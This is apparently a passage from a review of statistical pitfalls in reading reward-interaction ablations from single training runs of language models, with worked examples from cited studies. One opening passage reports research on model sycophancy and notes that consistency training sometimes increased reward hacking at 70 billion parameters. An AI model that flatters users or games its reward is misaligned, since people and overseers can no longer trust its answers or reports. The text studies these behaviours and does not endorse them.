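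However, Africa and Mani did not vary the second factor in isolation. They attribute the protection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they used ready-made instruction-tuned models, which had also been through other training, and any part of that training could be responsible. They also tested only two pairs of models. They ran five seeds for each method at 8 billion parameters and one at 70 billion, which gives some indication of the variation in consistency training but almost none of how the result would vary with a different tuning recipe. There may be further complications at 70 billion parameters, where consistency training tended to increase reward hacking, although it reduced it in 63% of runs across the whole study.

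The direction of the interaction is still plausible. Earlier work had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani explain the conflict with their own result by noting that ordinary models already give mostly honest answers, so consistency training reinforces honesty, whereas their models were already sycophantic. Similarly, earlier tuning may give the second stage more honest answers to reinforce. In a control experiment, training on the model's own outputs without selection or scoring did not increase sycophancy, so further fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

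### The contrasts side by side

The last column below gives the value that σ across runs must stay under for the contrast to be significant at the 5% level, ignoring separate evaluation noise. The calculation accounts for cells that involved no training. Contrasts are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Interaction | Outcome metric | Contrast | Reported runs per cell | Significant if σ is below |
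|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Detail × relevance, precision on | Claims supported | −5.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| | | Supported claims per answer | −4.5 claims | 1 | 1.1 claims |
| | | Win rate | +4.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Weng and colleagues, scoring only | Code × rubric, global on | RewardBench v2 | −0.3 | no training | – |
| Weng and colleagues, training | Rubric × global, untrained baseline | IFEval | −6.5 | 1 | 1.9 |
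| | | WritingBench | −2.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Maths × puzzles, code on | Maths tests | −10.4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| | | Code tests | −2.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| | | Puzzle tests | −8.2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Puzzles × code, maths on | Maths tests | +0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| | | Code tests | +17.9 (one outlying score) | 1 | 4.6 |
| | | Puzzle tests | −3.0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Sum of all interactions among five domains | GPQA-Diamond | −30.2 | 1 | 6.3 |
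| | | IFEval | +0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Africa and Mani | Consistency training × ready-made tuning | Sycophancy rate (lower is better) | −20.0 | 5 seeds per method at 8B, 1 at 70B | two model pairs, too few to judge |

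## Errors in reading interactions from single runs

Most published comparisons of combined rewards use one training run per cell. Four single runs give a noisy estimate of the interaction contrast. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the contrast has a standard deviation of 4. Two exactly additive rewards will then look super-additive by more than 3 points about 23% of the time, and sub-additive by more than 3 points just as often.

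With five rewards there are ten pairs to examine. Suppose an experimenter trains the baseline, each reward alone and every pair, once each, and all ten pairs are in fact additive:

| σ, points | Standard deviation of one contrast | Chance that a given pair shows an excess above 3 points | Chance that at least one of ten pairs does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% | about 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 23% | about 70% |
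| 5 | 10 | 38% | about 87% |

The last row is realistic for some set-ups. Verma (2026) reports a σ of about 5 points in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*.

If the ten contrasts were independent, the chance in the middle row would be 92%. But all ten use the same baseline run, and pairs with a reward in common also share the run that used this reward alone. Two contrasts have a correlation of 0.5 if their pairs share a reward and 0.25 if they don't. This makes it somewhat less likely that there will be any false alarm, but false alarms also tend to occur together. If the run with A alone happens to score 3 points too low, all four contrasts involving A rise by 3 points, and A seems to interact positively with every other reward. The 16-run half-fraction avoids this because its contrasts are uncorrelated, and their standard deviation is half as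 large. Even so, with σ at 2 points, at least one of them exceeds 3 points by chance half the time.

### The best of several metrics or checkpoints

Reporting the most favourable of several metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If σ is 2 points on each of three metrics, an additive pair shows an excess above 3 points on at least one metric 54% of the time when the metrics are independent and 43% of the time when their correlation is 0.5. Choosing the most favourable checkpoint has the same effect, but each extra checkpoint adds less to the chance of a false alarm because neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores.

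In an example from Verma, whether a combination looked good depended on the metric. The experiment compared four ways of keeping training stable, including COMBO, which combined several stabilizers. COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40 but the lowest peak training reward within 100 steps. The second comparison was unfair because COMBO's run had not completed the 100 steps. In another case, a 14-billion-parameter model's 16.7-point gain from training became a 23.6-point loss when the evaluation let the model reason before answering.

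### Calling leave-one-out drops synergy

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Classifier Synergy*, used four rewards to steer an image generator, whose pictures helped train an image classifier. The classifier's average accuracy was 66.36% with all four rewards. Removing any one of them lowered it by 0.82 to 2.29 points, and the researchers concluded that all four "contribute synergistically". But removing a reward removes both its own effect and its interactions with the others, so accuracy would also drop each time if the four rewards helped independently.

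Their other results allow a rough check. The reward for images that resemble their class but differ from each other raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points when used alone. Removing it from the full set lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so the other three rewards made it slightly less useful, if anything. But the drops from removing each of the four rewards add up to 6.0 points, while the total gain is only 4.9, which suggests super-additivity somewhere in the mixture. Both calculations assume that all the variants started from the same classifier. With one score per variant, neither result is strong evidence. The excess of 1.2 points would be significant only if σ were below 0.16.

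People can misread a table even when all four cells are there. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveThinking*, trained an assistant for live shopping broadcasts in two stages. They fine-tuned it on a larger model's best answers, then used reinforcement learning. They also tested the method on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents:

| Outcome metric, % | Neither stage | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Contrast |
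|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, shopping questions | 67.3 | 81.3 | 87.5 | 92.3 | −9.2 |
| Helpful, shopping questions | 56.5 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 96.8 | −13.7 |
| Exact answers, MuSiQue | 35.0 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 53.5 | −8.5 |

Sun and colleagues credit the "synergy" of the two stages for a result that neither achieves alone. Using both does give the best score on every metric, but all three interaction contrasts are negative, meaning the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. A ceiling partly explains this on the shopping questions, where adding the separate gains would predict scores above 100%. On MuSiQue, the additive prediction is 62.0%, well below the ceiling.

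### Explaining a difference of three answers

Sun and colleagues also removed each of three rewards from the second stage, and tested the results on 400 shopping questions:

| Rewards | Correct, % | Helpful, % | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and helpfulness | 91.5 | 95.0 | 349 |
| Correctness and brevity | 87.3 | 72.3 | 145 |
| Helpfulness and brevity | 79.3 | 96.8 | 152 |
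| All three | 92.3 | 96.8 | 153 |

Adding the brevity reward raised correctness from 91.5% to 92.3%, a difference of three answers out of 400. Sun and colleagues suggest that brevity encourages the model to find "more efficient and accurate reasoning paths". That may be true, but three answers are weak evidence for it. Even if the models had disagreed only on those three questions, all three would favor the same model by chance a quarter of the time. The judge model that marked the answers was also only 83% accurate when checked against human labels. The brevity reward did cut response length by more than half with no detectable loss of correctness, which is useful whether or not the explanation is right.

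A second explanation has a different problem. Sun and colleagues compare 91.5% with 87.3% and conclude that the helpfulness reward forces the model to reason better instead of just playing safe. But those two runs differ in two rewards, because one has helpfulness without brevity and the other has brevity without helpfulness. The comparison that changes only helpfulness is 92.3% against 87.3%, a gain of 5.0 points. So helpfulness may well improve correctness when the other two rewards are on. Whether it interacts with brevity depends on a missing cell:

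contrast = 92.3 − 91.5 − 87.3 + M(correctness only) = M(correctness only) − 86.5

If training on correctness alone gave a score above 86.5%, helpfulness and brevity would be super-additive for correctness.

### Treating undetectable effects as joint effects

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, turned four reward components into prompt instructions, without training the model. On 100 reasoning questions, accuracy was 73% with all four components, 75% without efficiency, 71% without reflection, 71% without diversity, and 73% with correctness alone. They rightly report that none of the differences is significant. They then say that the results fit an interpretation in which the components "act jointly" to shape how the model reflects on its answers.

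If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the loss from removing reflection runs from −10 to +14 points, so the component could be very valuable or quite harmful. If components compensate for one another, removing any one of them should cause a small loss, and removing them together should cause a large one. The version with correctness alone, which lacks the other three components, scored 73%, the same as the full version. These results therefore provide no evidence of a joint effect on accuracy, but they are too imprecise to rule one out.

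### Ranking components by the size of their drops

The largest drop in an ablation table may not mark the most important component if each variant was run only once. The difference between two drops then has a standard deviation of √2·σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 2 points and two rewards matter equally, their drops will differ by at least 2 points 48% of the time. With five equally important rewards, the largest and smallest drops will differ by 4.7 points on average.

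Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, tested whether such a ranking was justified. Their system carries out machine learning research and writes papers, which four judge models score from 1 to 10. They removed four of its components in turn, using ten research tasks and three underlying models:

| Component removed | Average drop | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to external tools | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
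| Reflection on failures | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Permanent record of the research | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Separate controller | 1.12 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.35 |

All four average drops are significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of the six pairwise differences between them is (every corrected p = 1.000). Woo and colleagues therefore decline to rank the components. A different component ranks first for each of the three models, and the controller falls from first with Sonnet 4.5 to last with Sonnet 4.6.

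The paper describes the contributions as "separable", which would be wrong if it meant additive. The drops from removing each component sum to 4.25 points, but the full system averages 4.57 on a scale that starts at 1, so there are only 3.57 points to lose. On these averages, the components must interact. However, the p-values imply a standard error of about a third of a point for each drop, so the evidence for an interaction is only suggestive.

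### Significant with B, not significant without it

Suppose switching on A raises accuracy by 5 points when B is on and by 2 points when B is off, each with a standard error of 2. The first effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the second isn't (p = 0.32), but the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8 (p = 0.29). Its 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 8.5 points, so these results don't establish that A works only in combination with B.

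Gelman and Stern named this error in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). The 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, but the problem also arises when two p-values are far apart. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most people consider very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would dismiss. The two estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

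Gelman and Stern write of the "ubiquity" of the error, which is an informed judgement rather than a count, and illustrate it with one theoretical example and two applied ones. But we can calculate how often the error would produce a false interaction. Suppose A has the same effect with B on and with B off, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Half the time, one test will be significant and the other won't. With 80% power, this still happens 32% of the time. So anyone who infers interactions from this pattern will regularly find them between rewards that are additive.

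The same reasoning can hide a real interaction. If A adds 3 points with B on and takes away 3 with B off, each with a standard error of 1.6, neither effect is significant (p = 0.06), but the difference of 6 points is (p = 0.008). The interaction contrast needs its own test. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is too conservative because, as an article in The Psychologist explains, the two intervals together are about 40% wider than the interval for the difference if the effects are independent.

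### Error bars for the wrong kind of variation

Error bars on benchmark scores usually account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. Verma adds that variation between checkpoints of one run is not a substitute for variation between runs.

Yu and colleagues' prompt study, which involved no training, shows that an error bar can be a poor match for the variation that matters. In one session, they tested a model 21 times on the same 100 questions, using seven prompts and three randomness settings, and every score was between 72% and 75%. In a later session, the same model scored 81% on the same questions. They attribute the shift of about 7 points to variation between sessions of the online service and account for it with their usual intervals of about ±9 points.

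Those intervals measure the uncertainty from sampling questions, but the questions had not changed. They are much too wide for the variation within the first session, and they don't measure the variation between sessions. If M00, M10 and M01 came from the first session and M11 from the second, the shift would add about 7 points to the interaction contrast. Testing on 10,000 questions would shrink the error bar but would not remove those 7 points.

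### Effects reported because they were large

Suppose two rewards have a true contrast of +3 points, σ is known to be 2, and each cell has one run. The estimate has to exceed 7.8 points to be significant, which happens 11% of the time. These significant estimates average 9.8 points, more than three times the true value. A literature that reported only significant interactions would therefore greatly exaggerate them, even if every researcher did the calculations correctly.

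Picking the largest result has the same effect, even without a significance test. In the example with ten additive pairs and σ = 2 points, the largest of the ten contrasts is between 4 and 5 points on average.

Verma reports using small tests to choose between checkpoints of a search agent. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. The larger test could correct this error because it measured one particular model, but correcting an inflated interaction takes new training runs in all four cells.

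### When single runs are good evidence

Some effects are too large for ordinary variation to explain. When Sun and colleagues removed the helpfulness reward, the share of helpful answers fell from 96.8% to 72.3%. σ, the standard deviation between runs, would have to be nearly 9 points for that difference to fall short of significance. The model still answered 87.3% of questions correctly, so training had not collapsed. An interaction contrast has to be about four times σ to be significant, and σ has to be estimated separately, for example from repeated runs of one cell.

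Verma rechecked earlier claims in the book in this way. A plateau in maths training was large enough for the claim to hold. Verma retracted a claim that compressing the model's weights to 4 bits did not reduce quality, which had come from one seed. The evidence that full fine-tuning made the model worse at extended reasoning was stronger than first stated.

Related runs can also stand in for replicates. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, nearly every run on the Qwen2.5 models showed cross-objective interference, whichever way they combined the rewards. Luck is a poor explanation for such a consistent pattern, though it could explain a single run. Similarly, if training collapsed in all four runs without a certain reward and in none of the four runs with it, a split that clean would occur by chance only one time in 35. This is good evidence that the reward prevents collapse in that family of recipes.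 It is weaker evidence about other recipes, since related runs can share a bug or an unfortunate setting. It also doesn't give the size of an interaction.

Some measurements need only one run because they average over many observations and barely depend on the seed. Verma's example comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check. The share of drafted tokens that the large model accepted varied little between prompts or randomness settings, and Verma put the uncertainty from a single seed at about ±2 percentage points. Verma does not extend this argument to a 2-point accuracy gain from training or to a claim that a method is stable.

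The strongest practical argument for single runs is that nobody can repeat the largest ones. If journals and laboratories demanded five seeds per cell for a run that takes 70 days, nobody would publish ablations at that scale, and a single comparison is more informative than none. One run is enough to show that a recipe can reach a certain score. It is also enough for choosing which of two finished models to deploy, because that choice depends on the models, not on what the recipe would produce next time. Error bars based on test questions are appropriate for that choice.

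One run per cell on a large model can also check an interaction predicted from repeated runs on a small model. If σ is 1 point, a contrast of +7 would reasonably support a prediction of +8, but an unpredicted contrast of +2 would be too small to establish even the interaction's sign.

### Questions to put to an ablation table

- How many separately trained models are behind each score, and does the error bar describe variation between them or only between test questions?
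- How many test answers does the difference amount to?
- Do the two rows differ in only one reward?
- Are all four cells there for the pair in question? If one is missing, what score in that cell would reverse the conclusion?
- If all four cells are there, what is M11 − M10 − M01 + M00, and is it more than about four times σ for single runs?
- Did the researchers test the difference between two effects, or only note that one was significant and the other wasn't?
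- How many pairs, metrics and checkpoints could they have reported, and did they choose before seeing the results?
- Would the ranking of components change if each score moved up or down by σ?
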